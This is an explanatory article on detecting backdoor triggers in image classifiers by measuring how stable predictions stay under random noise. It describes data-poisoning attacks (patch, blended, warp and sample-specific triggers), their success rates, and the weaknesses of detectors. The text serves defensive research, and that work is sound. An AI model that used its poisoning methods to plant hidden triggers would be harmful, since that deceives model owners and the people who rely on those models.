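# Prediction stability under input noise as a sign of a backdoor trigger

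## Backdoors, triggers and what a detector has to decide

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might identify staff correctly for years, yet identify anyone wearing one particular pair of glasses as the head of the company. Some papers call a backdoor a "trojan". Because the attacker keeps the trigger secret, the model's owner cannot simply try it and has to look for indirect signs. One possible sign is a prediction that stays unusually stable under random noise. If the owner adds random noise to many copies of a clean input (one without a trigger), the model's prediction tends to change now and then, whereas with a triggered input it often stays the same.

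Backdoors are a practical worry because few people train their own models from scratch. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described how users lose control of training when they pay an outside company to do it, or when they download a finished network and adapt it to a new task. Even without controlling the training, an attacker may succeed by slipping a few images into someone else's training set.

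Somebody has to put a backdoor into a model, whereas an adversarial example is an input with a small, carefully computed change that fools a model nobody has tampered with. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, separates the two because an adversarial change usually works on only one image, while a trigger works on arbitrary images. Gu and colleagues point to "universal" perturbations, single patterns that fool an untampered model on many different images, so this distinction is less firm than the difference in origin.

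### From pixels to a predicted class

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide them by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1.

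A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants (biases) and applies a simple non-linear function. Near the end the image $x$ has become a feature vector $f(x)$, and the last layer turns that vector into one score per class, the logit: $z_k = w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

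$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. If the top logit drops from 4 to 3, that class's probability falls to 0.67, but the prediction stays the same. The prediction changes only when the input crosses a decision boundary, where another class becomes the most probable. Noise can therefore lower the model's confidence without changing its prediction.

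Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the labels of the training images. It does not check whether those labels are correct.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

The usual way to exploit this is data poisoning. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *STRIP*, a paper on a detector that blends other images into the input. They took 50,000 images of handwritten digits, stamped a small square in the bottom right corner of 600 of them, and relabeled those 600 as "7". A network trained on the whole set classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of stamped digits as 7, whatever the actual digit was.

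Nearly every paper on backdoors reports clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, which the attacker chooses. If the test includes images that already belong to the target class, a ten-class model with no backdoor will still have an attack success rate of around 10%.

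Why does the network learn the square at all? Among the 600 stamped images are threes and eights with the label 7, while thousands of clean threes and eights have their proper labels. The shape of the digit cannot account for the difference and the square can. The loss falls once some feature inside the network responds to the square and adds enough to the logit of the 7 to outweigh whatever the digit contributes. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, put this as an inequality. If the trigger shifts the feature vector from $f(x)$ to $f(x)+d$, the target class $t$ beats every other class $j$ by a margin $\Delta$ when

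$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot f(x) + (w_t - w_j)\cdot d + (b_t - b_j) \ge \Delta .$$

The first term is the image's own contribution, which normally counts against the target when the image belongs to another class. The other two terms together have to offset this.

Gu and colleagues found parts of their own backdoored networks that fit this account. In a digit classifier, some first-layer filters had specialised in the trigger. In a traffic-sign classifier, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Demon in the Variant* that a trigger can work without the objects it was trained on. They poisoned a traffic-sign dataset with 200 stamped images, 0.5% of the total, all from a single class. The resulting model classified 54.6% of triggered images from all classes as the target class. The figure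 was 98.7% when they put the trigger on random pictures that belonged to none of the classes.

Ordinary testing misses backdoors because test sets contain clean images. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger and trained a network for each of the 90 pairs of source digit and target digit. Each network's error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and sometimes lower. They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and their backdoored traffic-sign model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

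In most experiments, the backdoored network assigns all triggered inputs to one target class ("all-to-one"). Gu and colleagues also trained an "all-to-all" version, which classifies a triggered 3 as a 4, a triggered 4 as a 5, and so on. The output of that network depends on the digit as well as the trigger.

### Kinds of trigger

The square is a patch trigger, which replaces the pixels in one small area and leaves the rest unchanged. The triggered version of an image $x$ is $(1-m)\,x + m\,p$, where the mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, $p$ is the pattern, and multiplication is pixel by pixel. Patches are often bright and high in contrast, and anyone who looks at the image can see them.

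A blended overlay spreads the pattern faintly over the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mix a pattern $k$, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the photograph $x$ as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, no pixel changes by more than 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the overlay is easy to overlook even though it changes thousands of pixels in a coordinated way. Adding 115 such images to a face dataset of around 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 80%. The attacker can also use a faint overlay in the poisoned training images, where a human might notice the pattern, and a stronger one later to trigger the backdoor.

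Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, use a slight warp of the image as the trigger instead of an added pattern. They lay a coarse grid over the image, shift its points by small random amounts, and bend the image smoothly to follow, then apply the same warp to every image they poison. On CIFAR-10 they reached 94.15% clean accuracy and a 99.55% attack success rate. Their first networks learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, so they added training images with a randomly disturbed copy of the warp and the correct label. This forces the network to respond to the chosen warp and not to similar ones. It also makes the trigger very exact, which raises the question of whether it survives noise.

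A sample-specific trigger is different for every image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) train a separate network to hide a short string of text in a picture as additive noise whose pattern depends on the picture. They call the trigger invisible, although on ImageNet photographs the largest change to a pixel is about 83 of 255 brightness levels. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time, but only 23.3% of the time when they gave an image the trigger made for another image. On a set of faces, the swapped triggers still worked 98.1% of the time. They guess that faces are so alike that the trigger generalises. "Sample-specific" describes how the attacker makes the trigger, and the network may still respond to something that all the triggers share.

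Finally, a trigger may work only on some source classes. Tang and colleagues get this effect by training on stamped images of the source class with the target label, along with cover images, which are stamped images of other classes with their correct labels. The network then has to learn a rule that requires both the trigger and an object of the source class. They altered 2.1% of the training data, and the model misclassified 97% of triggered images from the source class and 12.1% of triggered images from the others. The prediction therefore depends on the rest of the picture as well as the trigger, as it does in the all-to-all attack.

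### Where a defender can look

Where a defender can look for a backdoor depends largely on what they have access to. Someone who has the training data can try to filter out the poisoned images. Many filters also need a network trained on that data, because they compare the internal representations of images that share a label. Tang and colleagues' filter needs the full dataset, access to the representations, and a set of trusted clean images 1% to 10% the size of the training set. Filtering doesn't help someone who buys a finished model, or protect against an attacker who edits the weights and leaves the data alone. Yu and colleagues cite one such attack that puts a backdoor into a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds.

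Model-level detection means deciding whether a model contains a backdoor without seeing any triggered input. For each class, Wang and colleagues search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images of all other classes to it, and they flag the model if one class needs an abnormally small pattern. They need the trained model and some correctly labelled images. The defender in *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) has the weights, about 1,000 unlabelled images and a list of possible target classes. Yu and colleagues need only the weights of the last layer, and no images. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, they caught 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean models, taking about a millisecond per model. Any noise test for whole models has to compete with those figures.

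Input-level detection is the narrower task of deciding whether a given input carries a trigger, typically while the model is in use. The defender may have very little access to the model or to clean data. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, distinguish white-box access (the model's parameters and perhaps its training data), grey-box access (some of the parameters, some validation data or a stand-in model) and black-box access, where the defender can only submit inputs and read the predictions. Their method works with black-box access and needs no clean images for comparison. The method of Gao and colleagues needs the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean images.

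Monitoring predictions under noise is best suited to input-level detection, because it needs only the predicted class for each noisy copy and some clean inputs to show how much predictions normally vary. It requires many queries per input, and it can't detect a backdoor until the attacker uses the trigger.

### Noise, and how to score a detector

To make a noisy copy of an image with Gaussian noise, one adds to each of its values a separate random number drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise scale σ sets how far a typical value moves. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, σ = 0.1 moves about two thirds of the values by less than 0.1, or about 25 of 255 brightness levels, and about 95% by less than 0.2, which makes the picture look grainy. At σ = 0.01, the typical shift is two or three levels and is hardly visible.

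The same σ disturbs images more in some datasets than in others, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of values in the image. At σ = 0.1, that length is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 2.8 for a 28-by-28 greyscale digit.

A detector usually gives each input a score and flags those that score above a threshold the defender picks. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs (or clean models, in the model-level task) that are flagged. Even a low rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a false positive rate of 1% means about a hundred false alarms for each real attack.

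To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the ROC curve, which shows the share of triggered inputs caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the chance that the detector ranks a random triggered input above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC can still have a serious weakness. Suppose 5% of clean images score higher than every triggered input, and the rest score lower. The AUC is then 0.95, but the defender cannot catch any triggered input without also flagging that 5% of clean images. This could easily happen when prediction stability is the score, if predictions on some clean images are as stable as those on triggered ones.

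A photograph of a dog with a small trigger square in the corner is, pixel for pixel, very close to one that the model correctly classifies as a dog, so one might expect a little noise to restore the correct prediction. *Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tests this expectation with a measure called $W_\sigma$, which is zero when every noisy copy of an input gets the same class. The first question is whether noise changes the prediction less often for a triggered input than for a clean one. If it does, the second is whether a steady prediction is enough to detect the trigger.

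## Measuring how much predictions change at noise scale σ

$W_\sigma$ comes from a simple count. One adds noise to the same input many times, counts how often the model returns each class, and calculates the entropy of those counts. The entropy is low when nearly all the noisy copies get the same class and high when they scatter over many classes. For an input $x$, a noise scale σ and a number of copies $n$, the steps are:

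1. Make $n$ noisy copies of $x$, drawing fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for every value in every copy.
2. Run each copy through the model and record its top class, ignoring the probabilities.
3. For each class $k$, divide the number of copies that got class $k$ by $n$. This is the vote share $p_k$.
4. Calculate

$$W_\sigma(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k ,$$

where a class without votes contributes zero.

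Suppose $n$ is 250 and a ten-class model classifies 150 noisy copies of a photograph as a dog, 60 as a cat and 40 as a deer. The vote shares are 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16, and the three terms of the sum are 0.31, 0.34 and 0.29, so $W_\sigma$ is 0.94 nats (the logarithm is natural). If the model classified 249 copies as a dog and one as a cat, $W_\sigma$ would be about 0.026, and if it classified all 250 as a dog, $W_\sigma$ would be zero. The maximum for ten classes is $\log 10$, or about 2.30, when every class gets 25 votes.

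$W_\sigma$ compares the predictions for the noisy copies with one another, not with the prediction for $x$. If noise changed the prediction from dog to cat for all 250 copies, $W_\sigma$ would be zero, just as it would be if no prediction had changed. To tell these two cases apart, a defender also has to record the class predicted for $x$, which takes one extra query.

Each measurement takes $n$ queries at one noise scale. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use the same sampling routine to build classifiers that provably withstand small changes to the input. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image through a 110-layer network, which took 15 seconds per image on one graphics card. At that speed, 250 copies take about 0.04 seconds. Measuring clean inputs for comparison takes more queries. Grosse and colleagues considered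 250 unlabelled inputs with 250 copies each sufficient, or 62,500 queries in total.

### Its origin as a measure of overfitting

Grosse and colleagues originally set out to measure overfitting, not to find triggers. The first version of their paper, from June 2020, is titled *A new measure for overfitting and its implications for backdooring of deep learning* and calls the quantity "local wobbliness". An overfitted model has adapted to its particular training examples instead of the general pattern behind them. They expected its decision boundary to twist around individual points, so that small changes to an input would often change the predicted class.

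They derived the measure from the bias–variance decomposition, a standard way of splitting a model's expected error into a systematic part (bias) and a part that comes from variation in its predictions (variance). Usually the variation comes from training the model again on different data. Grosse and colleagues kept one trained model and varied the input instead, so that they could measure the variance around a single point. If $F(x')$ is the vector of class probabilities for a noisy copy $x'$ and $\bar F$ is its average over the noise, the variance part of the cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers) is, in their decomposition,

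$$-\sum_k \bar F_k \log \bar F_k .$$

This is the entropy of the average prediction, and it can be large even when the predictions don't vary. If the model gives every noisy copy the same probabilities, 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat, the expression equals 0.67. Grosse and colleagues then replaced each probability vector with a vote for its top class. This removes the problem because the entropy is now that of the vote shares, which is zero whenever all the copies get the same top class. Their stated reasons were that votes are easier to interpret and that one can count them even when a black-box model returns only its top class. They called the result $W_e$, with "e" for cross-entropy, and it later became $W_\sigma$.

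The same paper defines a second form for models trained with squared error:

$$W_v(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big(F(x') - \mathbb{E}_{x'}F(x')\big)^2 .$$

$W_v$ is the variance of the model's outputs. If $F$ contains probabilities, $W_v$ rises when noise lowers the model's confidence, even if the top class never changes. $W_e$ stays at zero in that case. One can also calculate $W_v$ from votes. Its sum over the classes is then $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which is 0.56 for the split of 150, 60 and 40, and 0.008 for 249 to 1. The entropy form, $W_e$, gives more weight to rare changes. With two classes, if one copy out of 250 gets a different prediction, $W_e$ reaches 3.8% of its maximum and $W_v$ reaches 1.6%. Grosse and colleagues reported mostly similar results for both forms and concentrated on $W_e$.

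A defender who can read the logits may learn more from each noisy copy than by computing $W_\sigma$, which uses only the top class. To predict which networks would do well on new data, Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, measured a related quantity, the variance of a network's average output under Gaussian input noise. For four types of image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this variance and the test loss was 0.65 when measured on the logits and 0.38 after the softmax. When a network is very confident, the softmax is nearly flat, so even a large change in the logits barely changes the probabilities. Votes are coarser still, since a logit can change a lot without changing the top class.

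### How precise 250 copies are

The vote shares are estimates. With 250 copies, a share of 60% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a second measurement on the same image will give a slightly different $W_\sigma$. The difference hardly matters for an input whose copies split 150 to 60 to 40, but it matters more when $W_\sigma$ is near zero, where a defender expects to find the triggered inputs.

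Suppose all 250 copies get the same class. If the true chance of a change is $q$, this happens with probability $(1-q)^{250}$, which stays above 5% as long as $q$ is below about 1.2%. Cohen and colleagues give the general rule that, after $n$ unanimous copies, one can claim with confidence $1-\alpha$ only that the true probability of the top class is at least $\alpha^{1/n}$. For 250 copies, the change rate could therefore still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence, or 2.7% at 99.9% confidence. To rule out a change rate above 0.1% at 95% confidence, a defender needs about 3,000 unanimous copies.

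A change rate of 1.2% corresponds to an entropy of about 0.065 if the model assigns all the changed copies to the same class. Two inputs that both score zero can therefore have different true values, and no threshold on the measured score can separate them. Some clean inputs will also score zero by chance. If an input's true change rate is 0.5%, there is a 29% chance that all 250 copies get the same prediction.

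The number of copies needed depends on the task. Cohen and colleagues often needed only 100 to identify the most common class under noise. With 100 copies, their procedure returned no answer for 12% of ImageNet photographs because the vote was too close, and with 10,000 copies this fell to 1%. They used 100,000 copies to prove a lower bound on the top class's share. Detecting triggers with $W_\sigma$ is closer to identifying the most common class, the easier task, provided that clean inputs change class often. If their true change rate is 16%, about 40 of the 250 copies will change class, which is hard to confuse with zero.

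The entropy estimate also has a systematic error, because it tends to come out too low. The extreme case is a single copy, for which $W_\sigma$ is zero whatever the model does. With two copies it can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, explain the general reason. Each vote share is correct on average, but entropy is a concave function of the shares (its graph bends downwards), so random errors in the shares lower the average result. To a first approximation, the shortfall is

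$$\frac{K-1}{2n},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes that can occur. For ten classes this is 0.045 with 100 copies, 0.018 with 250 and 0.002 with 2,000. Grosse and colleagues observed that the mean of $W$ went up as they increased $n$, as one would expect from this bias. The growth need not mean that the extra copies had revealed anything new about the model.

Adding the shortfall back gives the Miller–Madow correction. If $K$ is the total number of classes, the correction is the same constant for every input, so it doesn't change their ranking or a detector's AUC. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes a version that counts only the classes that received votes. It adds 0.004 to the split of 150, 60 and 40, and nothing to a unanimous vote, so it slightly widens the gap between them. These corrections are small next to the differences a detector looks for. The bias would do more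 harm if someone measured clean inputs with 2,000 copies and suspicious ones with 100, because the smaller sample alone would make the suspicious ones look more stable. Using the same $n$ for every input avoids this.

### What a little noise does to the logits

When σ is small, one can predict the effect of the noise without drawing any copies. Erichson, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-response Analysis for Rapid Detection of Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, start from the gradient $\nabla Z_k(x)$, the list of rates at which the logit of class $k$ changes as each input value changes. (They write $Z_k$ for the logit.) Over a short distance the logit behaves almost like a straight line, so noise $\sigma\eta$, with every $\eta_i$ an independent standard normal number, changes it by

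$$\Delta Z_k \approx \sigma\sum_i \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}\,\eta_i .$$

The average of this sum is zero. Because the $\eta_i$ are independent, their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\Delta Z_k] \approx \sigma^2 \sum_i\left(\frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 = \sigma^2\,\lVert\nabla Z_k\rVert^2 .$$

Doubling either σ or the length of the gradient at the input doubles the typical change in the logit. Erichson and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 networks by drawing noise 1,000 times, and it matched the observed spread when σ was small enough.

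The rule applies to networks with any kind of output. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) applies it to models that predict how a scene will develop after an action. For these models, the expected squared change of the whole output is σ² times the sum of the squares of all the partial derivatives. In every task, that sum was smaller after training on noisy images.

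The formula fails once the noise is large enough to move the input to where the gradient is different. Erichson and colleagues show this with a small backdoored digit classifier. If the straight-line approximation held at every scale, the average change of each logit would stay at zero. But as they increased σ towards 10, the logits of clean digits drifted towards the target class, which they describe as a "sink". At such scales a backdoored model may classify most noisy copies of a clean digit as the target class, and $W_\sigma$ can then fall again for reasons unrelated to the input. Erichson and colleagues use this effect to judge whole models, with what they call a titration score.

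To get from logits to votes, one needs the margin $m(x) = Z_a(x) - Z_b(x)$ between the top class $a$ and its nearest rival $b$. The prediction changes when noise pushes the margin below zero. In the straight-line approximation the margin changes by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\nabla m\rVert$, so the chance of a change is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma\lVert\nabla m\rVert}\right),$$

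where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal number falls below $t$. With a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 10, for example, the chance is $\Phi(-4)$ at σ = 0.05, or about 3 in 100,000. At σ = 0.2 it is $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%. A prediction can therefore be steady because the margin is large or because the margin hardly reacts to the input. $W_\sigma$ alone cannot tell these apart.

### Why the choice of σ matters

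The ratio $m/\lVert\nabla m\rVert$ has a simple geometric meaning. If the decision boundary is flat, it is the distance $d$ from the input to the boundary, and the chance of a change becomes

$$\Phi(-d/\sigma).$$

This expression does not depend on the number of pixels. Noise moves a CIFAR-10 image in 3,072 directions, but only movement perpendicular to the boundary can take it across, and that movement has standard deviation σ for an image of any size.

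Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied this relation in reverse in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, using the error rate to estimate the distance to the boundary. If noise with σ = 0.1 changes 1% of predictions, a flat boundary must be about 0.23 away from the original image. The typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 5.5 away from the original, more than 20 times as far, but 99% of the copies keep their class.

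Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the relation holds. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used an adversarial attack to search for the nearest misclassified point. Most images lay close to the line that the flat model predicts. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of copies at σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" would be 0.246 away, and the attack found one at 0.189. It also found an image only 0.024 away that the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. A single flat boundary therefore doesn't describe all the errors near an image, but it is still good enough to show how σ affects the measurement.

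In a hypothetical example, a clean image is at distance 0.2 from a flat boundary and a triggered image is at distance 0.8. With only two classes, $W_\sigma$ can't exceed 0.69.

| σ | Chance of a change, clean | Chance of a change, triggered | $W_\sigma$, clean | $W_\sigma$, triggered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003% | about 0 | 0.0004 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | about 0 | 0.11 | about 0 | 0.11 |
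| 0.2 | 15.9% | 0.003% | 0.44 | 0.0004 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 25.2% | 0.4% | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 40.1% | 15.9% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 47.3% | 39.5% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

At σ = 0.05 the noise almost never carries either image across the boundary. With 250 copies, both images would score exactly zero more than 99% of the time, although the triggered image is four times as far from the boundary as the clean one. Their scores differ most around σ = 0.3, where the noise often carries the clean image across but seldom the triggered one. By σ = 3 the noise is so large compared with either image's distance from the boundary that the vote is close to even for both.

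A defender does not know these distances, which vary between images and between models. If the clean image were 0.02 from the boundary and the triggered one 0.08, the same gaps would appear at a tenth of the noise. Ford and colleagues found that networks trained on noisy images or adversarial examples tolerated larger σ before 1% of the copies were misclassified. In such a network, a σ that works well elsewhere may change no predictions for either clean or triggered inputs.

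A larger σ has a drawback that the flat boundary does not capture. Cohen and colleagues point out that the distribution of moderately noisy images hardly overlaps with that of natural images, so a network trained only on clean images may not classify noisy ones sensibly. They avoid this problem by training their classifiers on noisy images. Someone checking a model for a backdoor has to test the network as it is, and at a large σ the votes may depend mainly on how it responds to noise that was absent from its training.

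### Settings for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10

Grosse and colleagues tested the settings on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and on CIFAR-10. For Fashion-MNIST they trained small networks with an accuracy of around 88%, and for CIFAR-10 they used an 18-layer network with an accuracy of 91.8%. Above about 250, the number of copies made little difference, apart from the slow rise in the mean. The noise scale mattered much more, and its best value depended on the task.

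Very little noise was enough to reveal a difference between training and test images. One experiment measured $W$ for 250 training images and 250 test images, using 500 noisy copies of each, and compared the two distributions. On Fashion-MNIST, the values for training images were less spread out at σ of 0.025 and below, and on CIFAR-10 the difference was plain at σ = 0.0025. The model's predictions are steadier around images it was trained on. This is a caution for defenders, since a clean image can score low just because it was in the training set.

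The experiments that followed a network through training, when its decision boundary shifts a great deal, used σ = 0.15 and 2,000 to 5,000 noisy copies. Networks trained on adversarial examples with correct labels had the lowest $W$, and networks first trained on random labels, which is known to worsen overfitting, had the highest. Ordinary and backdoored networks fell in between, so $W$ measured only on clean images is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

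The size of the comparison group also matters. When Grosse and colleagues drew only 25 Fashion-MNIST images, the mean of $W$ shifted by more than 0.4 from one draw to the next. With 250 images, the largest shift was around 0.05, and results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Part of the variation arises because some classes have consistently higher $W$ than others. A comparison group of mostly ankle boots would therefore be a poor baseline for shirts.

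Grosse and colleagues did not clip the noisy values to the range from 0 to 1, so their copies contain brightness levels that no image file can store. If a model accepts only ordinary image files, clipping removes every negative draw from a black background pixel, which is half of its noise. Rounding to whole brightness levels also removes noise at the smallest scales. At σ = 0.0025, the noise is about 0.6 of one level, and rounding would erase it for more than half of the values. Scores from uploaded image files are therefore not directly comparable with published scores at the same nominal σ.

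Since no single σ suits every model and every input, it makes sense to measure $W$ at several scales, from one at which almost no clean predictions change to one at which most do. Five scales with 250 copies each take 1,250 queries per input. The defender can find the scales at which clean inputs change class often enough to be informative from the clean comparison group, without a triggered input. Each additional scale adds a chance of a false alarm. If the threshold at each of five scales flags 1% of clean inputs, and the defender acts on a flag at any scale, the overall false positive rate can reach 5%.

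## Controlled experiments on small image classifiers

Grosse and colleagues used $W_\sigma$ to test a common explanation of backdoors, that a network learns its trigger by overfitting. If this were right, a triggered input should lie close to a decision boundary, so noise would often change its prediction and $W_\sigma$ would be high. But $W_\sigma$ was low in the classifiers they backdoored for the test. Because they knew which trigger belonged to which network, they could also try each pattern on networks that had never learned it.

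### The shortcut view

They attribute the explanation to Wang and colleagues, who picture the space of images as divided into regions, one for each class. A backdoor adds a "trigger dimension" to this space. A short step in that dimension takes an image from any region into the region of the target class, which is why Wang and colleagues speak of "shortcuts". Suppose the trigger $T_t$ makes the model assign every image to class $t$. The smallest change that has this effect, $\delta_{\forall\to t}$, can then be no larger than the trigger itself, whereas reaching any other class should take a much larger change:

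$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

The first inequality follows from the definition. The second is an assumption about ordinary classes, and Neural Cleanse, their model-level detector, depends on it.

A network that has overfitted to the poisoned training images might assign the target class only to a narrow region of images around them. A new triggered image would then fall near the region's edge, where noise could change the prediction. But a shortcut to the target class can exist without such a narrow region. Wang and colleagues write that the network assigns an image with the trigger to the target class regardless of the image's other features, which suggests that the prediction would be stable under noise.

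In the shortcut account, the size of a change is the number of pixels it replaces, but the effect of Gaussian noise depends on distance. Turning a 4-by-4 black square white in a colour image changes 16 pixels and moves the image by $\sqrt{48}$, or about 6.9, on the 0-to-1 scale. If the nearest boundary were halfway along that path, it would be about 35 standard deviations away at σ = 0.1. High $W_\sigma$ is therefore a prediction of the overfitting account, but not necessarily of the shortcut account.

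### Attackers, networks and patches

Grosse and colleagues considered three attackers. The first poisons 15% of the training images and labels them all as the same target class. The second also poisons 15%, but changes each poisoned image's label to the next class. The third adds only about 250 poisoned images, because a victim who inspects the data might notice more. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the first two attackers each poison 9,000 images, while the third attacker's 250 are about 0.4% of the training set.

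The small network described for Fashion-MNIST has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 12 filters, followed by a layer of 50 neurons and the output layer. The CIFAR-10 experiments used ResNets, a common type of deep network in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. The five triggers tested were all patches, including a small one and a larger smiley face.

### Steady predictions where the trigger works

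When an image contained a working trigger, the prediction stayed the same under noise. Predictions varied much more on images without a trigger and on images with a pattern the network had not learned. The unlearned patterns served as a control, because a patch hides part of the picture, and this alone might have made the prediction steadier. Since they had no such effect, the difference must come from what the network learned about the trigger. Grosse and colleagues named the effect backdoor smoothing.

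Some of their triggers worked better than others, and a higher attack success rate went with a lower mean $W_\sigma$ on both datasets.

| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | relabels each class as the next | one target class |
| Networks trained | 10 | 24 |
| Cases in the analysis | 79 | 17 |
| Kendall correlation | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.58 | −0.77 |

With a Kendall coefficient of −0.5, the case with the higher attack success rate has the lower $W_\sigma$ in about three out of four random pairs. With a Pearson coefficient of −0.58, a straight line through the points accounts for about a third of the variation, and with −0.77 it accounts for about 60%.

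The analysis excludes triggers that did worse than random guessing, since a network that ignores a pattern may still reliably predict the original class. The correlation therefore applies only to triggers that work to some extent. On Fashion-MNIST, where each combination of network and target class counts as a case, this removed 19 of the 50 small-patch cases and 2 of the 50 smiley cases. On CIFAR-10, it removed four of the networks trained on the small patch. That should leave 20 networks, but Grosse and colleagues count 17. Their p-value for the Pearson correlation, 0.000075, is about what 20 networks would give.

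The Fashion-MNIST p-values are below one in ten million, but they overstate the evidence because the 79 cases come from only ten networks and so are not independent.

The correlation could also simply reflect how often each trigger fails. Suppose $W_\sigma$ is 0 for every image on which the trigger works and 0.6 for every image on which it fails. A trigger with a 90% success rate then has a mean $W_\sigma$ of 0.06, and one with a 50% success rate has a mean of 0.3. The correlation across such triggers would be perfect, even though predictions on successful images are equally steady for good and poor triggers. Testing whether better learning makes individual predictions steadier would require comparing only images on which the trigger succeeded.

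### Comparing batches of images

Grosse and colleagues next asked whether a statistical test could recognise a working trigger from the values of $W_\sigma$. They trained three clean networks and nine backdoored ones, three for each of three patches, and tried all five patches on each network. For each pairing, they compared $W_\sigma$ on a batch of patched test images with $W_\sigma$ on unpatched ones. They used the p-value as a score and calculated the AUC for telling working triggers from patterns the network had not learned.

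Levene's test, which compares the spread of the two batches by checking whether values lie farther on average from the centre of their batch in one than in the other, did best. Its AUC was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 with the first attacker, and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST, where the attacker had added only 250 images. On CIFAR-10, the Fligner–Killeen test, which compares spread using ranks, reached 0.89, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distributions, reached 0.80. No test scored below 0.94 on Fashion-MNIST.

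These figures come from only twelve networks. If each was tested with all five patches, only nine of the sixty combinations involved a working trigger. An AUC of 0.80 would then have a standard error of about 0.09, so the ranking of the two weaker tests on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance.

The tests compare batches of images, which is a more serious limitation for input-level detection. Suppose $W_\sigma$ is zero for all triggered images and for 30% of clean ones, and the remaining clean values are scattered around 0.5. With 25 images in each batch, Levene's test would almost certainly find the difference in spread. A defender who has to judge one image at a time would get an AUC of only 0.85, with false alarms on at least 30% of clean images. The published AUCs measure how well a defender can recognise a trigger after collecting many images that carry it, which few defenders will have done.

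Levene's test also doesn't distinguish uniformly high values of $W_\sigma$ from uniformly low ones. Both give a batch of images a small spread, so the test could flag a batch with high values just as it flags one with low values. A defender would need to look at the mean as well.

In some cases, Grosse and colleagues removed outliers because this improved the tests' performance. They counted a value as an outlier if it was more than 1.5 times the interquartile range away from the middle half of the data. If at least three quarters of the triggered images have $W_\sigma = 0$, the interquartile range is zero and every other value counts as an outlier. Removing outliers would then make a trigger look perfectly steady even if predictions varied on a fifth of the triggered images.

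### Does a steady prediction rule out overfitting?

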